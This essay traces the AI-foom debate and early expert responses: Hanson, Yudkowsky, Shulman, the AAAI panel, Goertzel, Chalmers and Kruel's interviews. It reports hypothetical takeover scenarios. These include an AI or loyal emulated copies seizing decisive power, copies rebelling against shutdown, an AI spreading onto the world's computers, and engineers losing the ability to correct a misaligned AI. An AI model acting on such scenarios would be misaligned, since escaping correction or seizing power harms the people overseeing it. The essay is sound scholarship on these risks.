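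Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that few developments in history had carried as much risk, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson, who listed these agreements, said their largest disagreement was about whether a single AI written by programmers would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1 per cent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

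### Engelbart's tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It improves a set of tools, uses them to build better tools, and sells almost nothing until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then pointed out that the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. By 1968 his team could show an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that the team could not get far ahead of the rest of the world because effective tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights,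 and those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a self-improving AI would be different.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had improved only a small part of the work. A word processor helps with typing, cutting and pasting, but the hard thinking happens in parts of the brain that no software can reach. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of writing is fighting the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent falls to 2 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote that things would have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. A small team also takes most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent rise in its productivity speeds up that progress by half a per cent. An AI that did its own research would keep far more of each gain.

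The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström was not sure this settled the matter. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (Häggström, 2013), he supposed that writing, which word processors speed up, makes up 2 per cent of research, and that the thinking inside an AI makes up 90 per cent. The remaining tenth, such as waiting for deliveries, would still become the bottleneck after a few rounds of improvement. Even if the thinking took no time, research would go only ten times faster. The AI might find ways to speed up the deliveries too, but Häggström wondered why people with word processors couldn't likewise speed up the rest of their work. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on an AI that can do nearly all of the work itself, or can quickly learn to.

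### A search that improves the searcher

Yudkowsky's theory began with what he called optimization power, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random, for example, will almost never form a working car. Natural selection and human thought both find arrangements this improbable, and he treated them as two kinds of search.

Yudkowsky distinguished between a process that searches and the things it finds, which rarely change the process itself. Evolution produced cats, for example, but cats did nothing to improve evolution, and people invented science without changing the brains they used to do it. Sex was a rare and important exception because it changed how evolution works by recombining genes. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would be the first search process able to redesign itself completely, so he thought past growth rates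 were a poor guide to what it would do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect sudden jumps. One was the cascade, in which one advance opens the way to the next. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. He guessed that something similar had carried humans past chimpanzees in only a few million years. Another was insight, such as the discovery of calculus, which makes a whole class of problems easy to solve.

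His example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further atoms that each splitting atom caused to split. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. The physicists raised it to 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. With a *k* of 0.9994, the pile would have looked almost the same, but the reaction would have died away.

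The most important item on the list was recursion, in which an improvement makes the system better at finding further improvements. Yudkowsky admitted that most programs that work on themselves make only limited progress. In his simplified example, an optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, makes itself 20 per cent faster and uses the time saved to look for more improvements. The total gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and never passes 25.

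Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built around 1980, rewrote its own rules of thumb, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion of a war game called Traveller, but then it stopped finding improvements. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the kind of abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. That may be right, but he was predicting that a later program would keep improving itself even though the best example he could name had stopped.

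The last was "magic", his word for advances that nobody can foresee, just as Victorians could not have foreseen nanotechnology. The possibility of such advances is a good reason to be unsure about what a smarter mind could do, but a weaker reason to expect that mind to be fast, because surprises can also be obstacles.

Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or improve explosively. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require the returns on improvement to fall within a narrow range, and he saw no reason to expect that.

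Hanson used history to test the theory that changes to the searcher matter most. If it were right, he reasoned, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the beginnings of natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He took five dramatic events from the fossil record and found that perhaps two fitted. He also doubted that writing had caused farming, or that scientific thinking alone had caused the Industrial Revolution.

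Yudkowsky said he had never thought to derive such predictions. He wanted to measure how fast designs improve, and population size is a bad proxy for that. If wolves evolve to hunt better but need more food, there may be fewer of them. Hanson replied that if the theory did not connect to the historical record, he hoped it connected to some other data, because otherwise he could not see how anyone could have much confidence in it. The complaint was fair, since Yudkowsky had said his theory had many adjustable parameters, and such a theory can fit almost any past. Yudkowsky answered that he needed only rough conclusions. If minds a million times faster replaced human engineers, he said, technological progress ought to speed up, whatever the exact curve. Hanson could accept that, because he also forecast an enormous speed-up.

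### Three speeds of growth

Hanson preferred ideas that thousands of economists had used and tested for decades. In June 2008 he had set out his forecast in an IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, which divided human history into periods of fairly steady growth separated by two abrupt changes of speed.

| Economy | Time to double | Speed-up over the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
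| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

Robin Hanson measured the hunters' economy by their population, which grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years. The economy doubled about nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so another jump in the growth rate might already be due. He thought it could come with little warning. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the world economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

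The forecast is less exact than the table suggests. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three weeks to three months, which is slower than the range Hanson printed. Hanson had used the same idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) to predict a doubling time of between one month and four years. He admitted in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers were "pretty poor". Häggström thought there were too few transitions to extrapolate from and too little explanation of why they should resemble one another. The forecasting group AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, also found it unclear how much weight such trends deserve. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series broke, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

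Hanson's case against a hard takeoff depended on where growth comes from, not on the exact dates. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a large improvement in one of them barely improves the tractor. Most gains are small and come from people who build and use things, and across an economy as large as the world's they add up to smooth growth. Hanson could find no single technology since 1950 that had visibly affected world growth. If AI also improved through many small steps in many places, no project would make enough of them to get far ahead of everyone else.

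Hanson also thought that useful knowledge tends to spread. He argued that humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees because useful genes cannot easily pass between species. Farmers and factory owners had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them, buy from them or hire their workers. Yudkowsky answered that people cannot copy a better brain design from a machine, so to them an AI's discoveries might as well belong to another species. Hanson asked why those discoveries would not spread to other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would not trade with the rest of the world instead of fighting it. He said he was still waiting for Yudkowsky to argue this point.

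### A toy model of the disagreement

A simple equation shows why the two could look at the same history and expect such different futures. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

dI/dt = cI^a

Here *I* is the AI's ability and *t* is time. The constant *c* sets the basic pace, and the exponent *a* says how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. With *c* = 1 and *I* = 1 at the start, three values of *a* give these results:

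| Time | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | |

When *a* is 0.5, ability still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *a* is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, like a bank balance with compound interest. When *a* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity after one unit of time. Real ability can't become infinite, so some limit missing from the equation would have to slow growth first. Hanson's account of history resembles an *a* of 1 with an occasional jump in *c*. Yudkowsky expected that an AI that redesigned itself would have a higher *a* than anything before it.

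At time 0.5 the three columns are still close together, so an early observer would struggle to tell which one they were in. The model also shows a gap in Yudkowsky's argument, because the exponent does not determine the unit of time. Even if *a* is 2, the unit could be an hour or thirty years. Growth can also stay manageable for a while if *a* is slightly above 1. At 1.1, the curve takes ten units of time to reach infinity, compared with one unit when *a* is 2.

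The equation treats ability as a single number, but Hanson doubted that one "smarts" parameter could summarise what different AIs can do. It also holds *a* and *c* fixed, although easy improvements run out and new ideas sometimes open up more of them. It leaves out factories, electricity bills and slow experiments. Most importantly, it includes only one AI, so it cannot settle whether one project would grow very fast alone. Hanson doubted this, though he agreed that the whole world might soon grow very fast.

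### Copied minds and loyal armies

Hanson expected the next jump in growth to come from whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. This would relieve the one shortage that affects every industry, human time and attention. He thought emulation would take two to six decades and writing an AI by hand would probably take longer.

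He also thought the first company to build a working emulation would be unable to take over the world. News of its success would attract enormous investment, and because there were a limited number of ways to build an emulation, the company would probably be no more than a year ahead. It would still need suppliers, customers and regulators, and the money from selling emulations would be too much to turn down. At most, a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

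Shulman accepted the technology and rejected the conclusion. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to employ, he pointed out, the project can set copies of its own staff to work on better emulations. He wrote *s* for the research done so far, *h* for the project's computing hardware, and *e* for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

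ds/dt = h × e(s)

where *e* rises as research makes the software more efficient. If *e* grows as a power of *s*, this is the toy model again, with hardware in place of *c*. Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times faster, and a government could supply it overnight by taking over the country's server farms. Shulman added that steady doubling would require a different relationship between *e* and *s* for every amount of hardware. That is true only for one fixed doubling time. If *e* simply rises in proportion to *s*, growth is steady with any amount of hardware, only faster or slower.

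The copies would also share aims. A state could scan a few able and loyal people, test the copies thoroughly, and restore them from backups if their values drifted. If the copies ran at a thousand times human speed, a one-day lead would give them almost three years of work. Shulman thought such a group could disarm everyone else.

Hanson replied that making money from emulations gives a company no advantage in making better ones, because its rivals can invest as well. He also did not expect copies to stay united, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. Shulman answered that in Hanson's future, owners would routinely shut down millions of copies whose skills had gone out of date. If owners could rely on the copies to accept this, they could also use them to seize power. If not, the copies would rebel, and the humans who owned everything would lose it. Hanson thought many outcomes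 between these two were possible. He suggested that owners could guarantee retired copies a slow, cheap life in virtual reality, or avoid training too many that would become obsolete together. He pointed out that many poor societies had accepted terrible inequality and early death without becoming totalitarian.

Neither could prove much about how hypothetical people would behave politically. But Shulman had found a route to sudden dominance that required only fast, loyal minds that were easy to copy. It did not depend on Yudkowsky's theory of optimization, or even on an AI that rewrote itself.

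Miller added that countries would race to develop emulations. Emulations would be expensive at first, but everyone could see that their price would fall, so governments would spend trillions to get ahead. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly and safely, yet each would do better by taking risks, whatever the other did. Hanson disliked this line of thought. In a post called "Total Tech Wars", he argued that people who believe they are in a fight to the death refuse to share or compromise, and so bring the fight about. He asked why emulation should be any more likely to cause a war than other big inventions, and worried that careless talk about winners taking everything could do harm.

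Yudkowsky objected that he had never used such inflammatory language and that the danger came from the technology. He argued that an unfriendly AI able to take over the universe would do so rather than trade with people, for the same reason a paperclip maximizer would. But this argument assumes the AI is already far enough ahead to take over, which was the point in dispute.

### Why speed mattered for survival

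The faster an AI improves, the more a head start matters. If ability doubles every month, as in the slower of Hanson's forecasts, a rival one day behind the leader is about 2 per cent weaker. If it doubles every hour, the same rival is weaker by a factor of nearly 17 million. At the monthly rate, other projects, companies and governments could still resist or bargain with a badly designed AI. At the hourly rate, the leading AI's goals, whatever they were, would probably decide what happened to everyone.

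The same arithmetic applies to correcting mistakes. Suppose engineers take a week to notice that an AI has the wrong goal and agree on a response. If the AI's capability doubles every month, it becomes less than a fifth more capable in that week. With hourly doubling, it goes through 168 doublings, and the engineers can no longer correct it. The premises about decisive power and a single attempt therefore both relied on a fast takeoff.

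On 30 November, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's position in a post called "Stuck In Throat". The summary ended with the claim that, if a hard takeoff is coming and nobody can prevent it, the only reasonable strategy is to be first with a friendly AI. Hanson said that he did not disagree with this, but he could not accept the predicted speed, because it left other teams no time to react and was far out of line with past growth and with what most AI researchers had told him. He also wondered whether an AI's makers could slow it down near human level to examine its goals, and whether fast emulations might monitor it. Yudkowsky, who had earlier joked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity," said that if he thought a hard takeoff impossible he would work on making people smarter, on emulation, or on AI that did not take off.

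A slow takeoff could still be dangerous. Shulman argued that a powerful group refrains from abusing others partly because it can trade with them or tax them. If machines did all the work for less than it costs to feed a person, that restraint would disappear, even if the change took many years. Hanson relied on property rights to protect people who could no longer earn a living, and he expected anyone who owned a small share of the new economy to live comfortably. People who owned nothing would have to depend on charity or politics, though a slow takeoff would at least give them some time to act.

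### The argument continues, 2011 to 2014

The blog debate ended in December 2008 without agreement. One of Hanson's closing posts was "What Core Argument?", which Yudkowsky followed with "What I Think, If Not Why". They met again in June 2011 for a live debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson wrote afterwards that the key question was how large the undiscovered insights into thinking in general would be. He thought a few huge insights might let a single team leap ahead, but he expected many small ones.

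Dai and Crowley note in the LessWrong entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that Luke Muehlhauser asked the Finnish writer Kaj Sotala in spring 2012 to summarise and analyse the whole dispute. Häggström found the 56-page result competent and fair, but thought it added very little to the original debate.

Dissent also appeared on LessWrong, where John Maxwell, a regular contributor, published *Why AI may not foom* in March 2013. He argued that an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers together might make progress at about the rate they do, and so take decades to double its own intelligence. He still worried that the first such AI might break into a large share of the world's computers and use them to become superintelligent.

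Yudkowsky returned to the subject that year with a long technical report. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much extra intelligence an AI gets back when it invests its intelligence in improving itself. He described three possible answers, using the *k* of the Chicago reactor:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each gain costs far more than the last. Even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
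- **Combustion (*k* just above 1).** AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and no single system dominates. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1).** One AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

His main evidence for an intelligence explosion was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*. This suggested that gains in intelligence had not become vastly harder to find. In a footnote he called this "incredibly oversimplified".

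Yudkowsky also used the reactor analogy more carefully in the report than in his 2008 posts. The Chicago reaction grew slowly because it needed the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If it had reached the same *k* without them, its intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Similarly, an AI that can improve by rewriting its software or renting existing computers could grow far faster than one that has to wait for somebody to build a chip factory. This gave a reason why the unit of time might be short, which the toy model lacks. Yudkowsky still described the problem as open, and he now wanted each side to write down its assumptions as curves that historical evidence could contradict, which is close to what Hanson had asked of him five years earlier.

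When the e-book came out, Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, reviewed the debate for Econlib (2013). He agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously. He wrote that clever people do not keep getting cleverer, even when they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Readers replied that an AI could edit its code, whereas people cannot edit their own brains, and that a process may level off far above human ability. Those are good answers to Caplan's claim that superintelligence is implausible, but they do not show that it would arrive quickly. Häggström read the same book that autumn and found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing than Hanson, but said that he did not know who was right and that both might be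 badly wrong.

In July 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made a new case for a fast takeoff, and Hanson responded with a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom". Hanson expected machines to become better than people at almost every mental task, and thought growth might be rapid and uneven. But he still wanted to know how a small project using a tiny fraction of the world's resources could become better at designing software than everyone else combined, as happens in Bostrom's scenario.

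## First responses from AI researchers and philosophers, 2009 to 2013

Hanson was relying on private conversations when he told Yudkowsky that most AI researchers disagreed with him about a sudden takeoff. Few researchers had written about it. Over the next five years several dozen did, along with some philosophers, and most of these researchers thought extinction unlikely.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term effects of AI. AAAI's published membership list has 25 names, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell. Several members were leading researchers. Tom Mitchell had written a standard textbook on machine learning, Sebastian Thrun had led the team whose driverless car won a desert race in 2005, and Andrew Ng would later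 help to make deep learning popular. None of the 25 came from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute at Oxford, but the panel's brief mentioned Good and Vinge and included responding to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Nineteen members met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 2009.

The panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They also contrasted their meeting with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The biologists had met during a moratorium on a rapidly advancing technique, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

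Even so, the panel wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were. Most of the other recommendations concerned nearer-term problems: protecting privacy, making machines explain their reasoning, deciding who is liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and preparing for malicious software that learns about its victims.

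The interim report is weak evidence on whether the argument is sound, because Horvitz and Selman recorded the panel's scepticism without giving the reasons for it. The panel proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Yet some members thought that the research needed to estimate that likelihood had not been done. The report does establish that a broad group of leading researchers had heard of the idea by 2009 and did not think it urgent.

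Students of AI met a more sympathetic account. The leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, included the end of the human race among the possible consequences of success in its third edition, dated 2010. Russell and Norvig warned that a system might misjudge the state of the world, pursue a badly specified goal, or learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended. They summarised Yudkowsky's chapter on Friendly AI as a design problem: build in friendliness from the start, expect the design to have flaws and the machine to change, and find checks and balances that keep its goals friendly anyway. All this took up a page or two of a book with more than a thousand, and they put no probability on the danger. (Russell began to warn about it publicly in 2014.)

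### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an American AGI researcher, had for a time held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, which had also helped fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008. He was still an adviser to the institute in October 2010, when people influenced by it filled the comments under one of his blog posts about his own project. One of them told him that to go ahead without being 100 per cent sure of safety was to commit the Holocaust.

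Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, described the "Scary Idea" as the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely" to end the human race by accident. He accepted that AGI was an existential risk and that the worst case was extinction, and rejected only the claim that extinction was likely. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for the claim, so he constructed one himself from four claims. LessWrong users criticized the essay in detail in a long thread, *Ben Goertzel* (2010).

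Goertzel found it fairly plausible that a mind picked at random would probably not care about people. But he wondered whether enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages a mind from "squashing other sentiences". He was no more certain of this than of its opposite. One forum member replied that the space of possible minds contains every combination of intelligence and empathy. Another sided with Goertzel and argued, much as Waser had, that a very intelligent machine would gain more from endless cooperation with people than from plundering them once. Someone replied by asking how much empathy people have for *E. coli* bacteria.

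The exchange then turned to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one cannot do everything at once. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor, answered that the principle compares trading with a weaker partner to ignoring it, but a superintelligence could also take the partner apart and build something more productive from the material. Like the reply to Waser, Nesov's answer depends on the premise about decisive power.

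Goertzel disagreed with the argument that human values are fragile and that a roughly human set of values would therefore soon go wrong. He pointed out that human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms and have survived. A reader replied that the main worry was that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to give a machine human values, not that a machine with those values would drift away from them. Goertzel himself called human values "nebulous and fuzzy" elsewhere in the essay, and thought a machine would learn them best by living among people. That avoids having to write them down, but as a commenter called FrankAdamek pointed out, what you can teach a mind depends on the mind, and even people who raise tigers with great care sometimes lose an arm.

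Goertzel responded to the claim that a hard takeoff was fairly likely and that people could not stop it. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until some AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress towards that level to be somewhat gradual, which would give people some warning.

**A hard takeoff from an unproven design would probably be fatal.** Goertzel had no strong sense of how likely this was, and expected experiments with early AGIs to show what the odds depended on. A forum member compared the problem to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in the parts its makers have not tested. Nobody could test the part of a self-improving AI that keeps it from killing everyone. The machine might correct its own bugs, but only if it agreed with its makers about what a bug was. The comparison is a good reason to expect mistakes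 but a weaker reason to expect fatal ones, since most bugs make a program less capable of doing anything.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He argued that a proof would apply to mathematical computers rather than physical ones, and would need an exact definition of safety, which nobody had. He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He wrote that his own GOLEM design came closer to provable safety than anything the institute had made public, but would need far too much computing power to run. One contributor to the *Ben Goertzel* thread agreed that a complete proof was out of reach and said it would be as likely to contain errors as the program. The contributor added that there were many options between waiting for a proof and hoping for the best, and criticized AI researchers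 who published everything and took no precautions.

Goertzel's own plan was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and study both their ethics and their thinking. Once people had a tested theory, they could decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. Delay could also do harm, because advanced AGI might cure diseases that kill people every day. He worried more about malicious people, who might misuse the early systems or rush to build a superhuman AGI that then did bad things "of its own volition". A reader asked whether this differed from the Scary Idea. The misuse does, but the rushed superhuman AGI is much the same danger, except that its builder is less scrupulous.

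The complaint that hurt most was about the missing argument. Goertzel described, in a mock dialogue, a typical conversation with the institute's supporters. They tell him that the argument is complicated and that he should read LessWrong. He says that he has read it, and asks for a formal version. They reply that nobody has had time to write one. One forum member found this odd, because Goertzel's summary matched what the member had been reading on the site for some time. Others thought that if nobody could answer him with a link, writing the missing document should be a priority. Someone suggested a two-page conference paper by Kaj Sotala. Goertzel's summary was accurate enough to show that he had understood the argument, but he was also asking for reasons to believe its premises. (Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell pressed the institute on similar points in 2012.)

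### Chalmers sets out the premises

In the same year David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, made a formal argument, though for a different conclusion. He had given a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard him speak. In an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Pigliucci complained that Chalmers would not define his main terms.

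The published paper does define them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was his label for superintelligence, a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argued in three steps:

1. **Equivalence.** People will build AI within centuries.
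2. **Extension.** If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. **Amplification.** If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

Each step holds only if no "defeater" intervenes. Chalmers's defeaters included disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate efforts to prevent them. He set generous time limits on purpose. Yudkowsky had predicted in 1996 that the Singularity would come by 2021, an estimate he later disowned. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it would more likely than not arrive before 2100.

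Chalmers gave two arguments for equivalence. One was that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The other was Yudkowsky's point about natural selection. Chalmers added that intelligent designers should be able to work faster. He supported extension by arguing that people can usually improve a technology soon after inventing it. Biological reproduction is an exception, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation might be another, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, but he expected emulations to help people find a method that could be improved.

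Amplification is Good's argument in a more exact form. If each machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, after 49 generations the latest machine will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. This growth relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead keep halving, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, progress stalls, as it had with Yudkowsky's self-improving compiler, and no machine will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first.

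Percentages of intelligence also assume that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and Chalmers admitted that the argument might work on one scale and fail on another. He therefore offered a version that doesn't depend on general intelligence. It requires only some ability, perhaps programming, that makes a person or machine better at building systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities would grow too if they were closely enough linked to it. He included the capacity "to take over the world" among the abilities people might care about, and said that each ability's link to the first needed a separate argument. Yudkowsky had mostly assumed that link in his case for decisive power.

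Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion might end disease and poverty or end the human race, though he did not conclude that people would probably die. He thought even a small chance of such an explosion was a good reason to study how to influence the result.

### The journal symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, followed it with 26 responses. Chalmers, in a reply also called *The Singularity*, sorted nearly all of them by their attitude to the idea:

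| Attitude to a singularity | Articles | Contributors include |
|---|---|---|
| Thought it likely | about 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber |
| Sympathetic | about 11 | Goertzel, Shanahan, Shulman and Bostrom |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
| Wholly sceptical | about 7 | Bringsjord, Greenfield, McDermott |

Six of the eight AI researchers who took part were in the top two rows, nearly the reverse of the AAAI panel's conclusion. Neither group was a random sample. The symposium attracted people who had views on the Singularity, and several had built their careers around general intelligence.

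Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, made the most direct attack on amplification. He argued that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions ruled this out, because each machine had to beat its designer by at least a fixed amount. This answered the logical objection but left open whether real machines could keep improving by that much. Chalmers conceded that he had no conclusive argument that they could, but pointed out that speed alone might produce something close to superintelligence, if a machine could do in one second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists did in years.

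Other sceptics thought a computer would lack something essential. For the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield it was understanding, for the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen a body, and for the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could give an AI a robot body and a society of other intelligent systems to grow up in. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers could never create a more powerful class of machine. Chalmers replied that mice and Einstein might well belong to the same class, so a machine could be superintelligent without belonging to a more powerful one.

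Hanson objected, unusually, that the conclusion was too weak to matter. Because average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade and culture was developing too, he argued, people might reach superhuman levels without any AI. Chalmers calculated that this rate would add 90 points in 300 years, a large gain but far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse. Hanson also suggested handling conflict between people and machines through laws and contracts, as societies already handle conflict between generations. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer far more powerful machines, or that the machines would respect human law unless their values were already close to ours. He cited native peoples facing invaders as an example of how such encounters can go.

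Goertzel used his article to develop the AGI Nanny from his 2010 essay. Chalmers argued that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time the nanny was ready, somebody would probably have a more intelligent ordinary AI.

Two contributors thought the subject was a distraction. McDermott worried more about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett worried more about society's dependence on the Internet. Chalmers answered that if there were even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people ought to be thinking hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment.

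Chalmers was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole argument might depend on it. A teacher at one of his talks proposed the best test of the thesis, a parody in which a "superteacher" could teach others to be better teachers still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Most people will suspect that human brains would soon limit the gains. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody has to explain why machine design would not run into its own limits. Philosophers still disagree about this, and Thorstad (2024) names Chalmers among those who have defended the singularity hypothesis at length.

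### Kruel's emails

The best direct evidence of what individual researchers thought comes from an amateur. Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu and had drawn the forum's attention to Goertzel's essay, was not convinced by the community's claims about AI and wanted to know what experts made of them. From 2011 to 2013 he emailed them and published their answers. The last version of his questionnaire, reproduced in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, had six questions:

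- By what years would there be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no global catastrophe?
- How much harder would it be to go from there to AI that was substantially better?
- Would AI ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research?
- How likely was an AI of professional human ability to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years?
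- How important was it to study the risks before trying to build such a system?
- How likely was human extinction within 100 years, if someone built an AI that could modify itself and was not provably safe?

Kruel had no fixed method for choosing people. He wrote to researchers with many citations or a good reputation, people he found on Wikipedia or by searching for technical terms, and anyone forum members suggested. He said he published every answer he had permission to publish. The respondents included pioneers of AI, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers.

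AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) covers interviews with 37 experts. Twenty of them gave full numerical answers when asked when human-level AI would arrive, with median dates of 2025 for a 10 per cent chance, 2035 for 50 per cent and 2070 for 90 per cent. Individual estimates differed widely. Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher, put the chance at 90 per cent by 2025, while Kevin Korb, who worked on machine learning at Monash University, put it at 10 per cent by 2050.

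AI Impacts concluded that most respondents seemed to find extinction implausible. These are some of the answers:

| Respondent | Chance of extinction from badly made AI |
|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | zero |
| Michael Littman | "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a tiny quantity |
| Nils Nilsson | 0.01 per cent this century |
| Tim Finin | 0.1 per cent |
| Brandon Rohrer | below 1 per cent |
| Peter Gacs | near 1 per cent |
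| Shane Legg | maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50 |

Hayes, known for his work on representing common-sense knowledge, called the idea "ludicrous". Littman, who studies how machines learn from reward, thought that if society collapsed, stupid people would be the cause, not clever machines. Nilsson, who had worked on AI since the 1960s, gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050. Legg, by then at DeepMind, did not think anybody had a good estimate of the risk in the period shortly after human-level AI. He nevertheless ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

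Some answers could not be summarized in a table. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, did not think it made sense to talk about a probability at all. J. Storrs Hall could imagine extinction if a military built an AI into a doomsday device and an opponent called its bluff. Michael Dyer of UCLA was certain that humans would lose their dominance over machines, and thought humans would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them. As his reply shows, someone could give a low probability of extinction without being confident about the future in general.

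### Multiplying the steps

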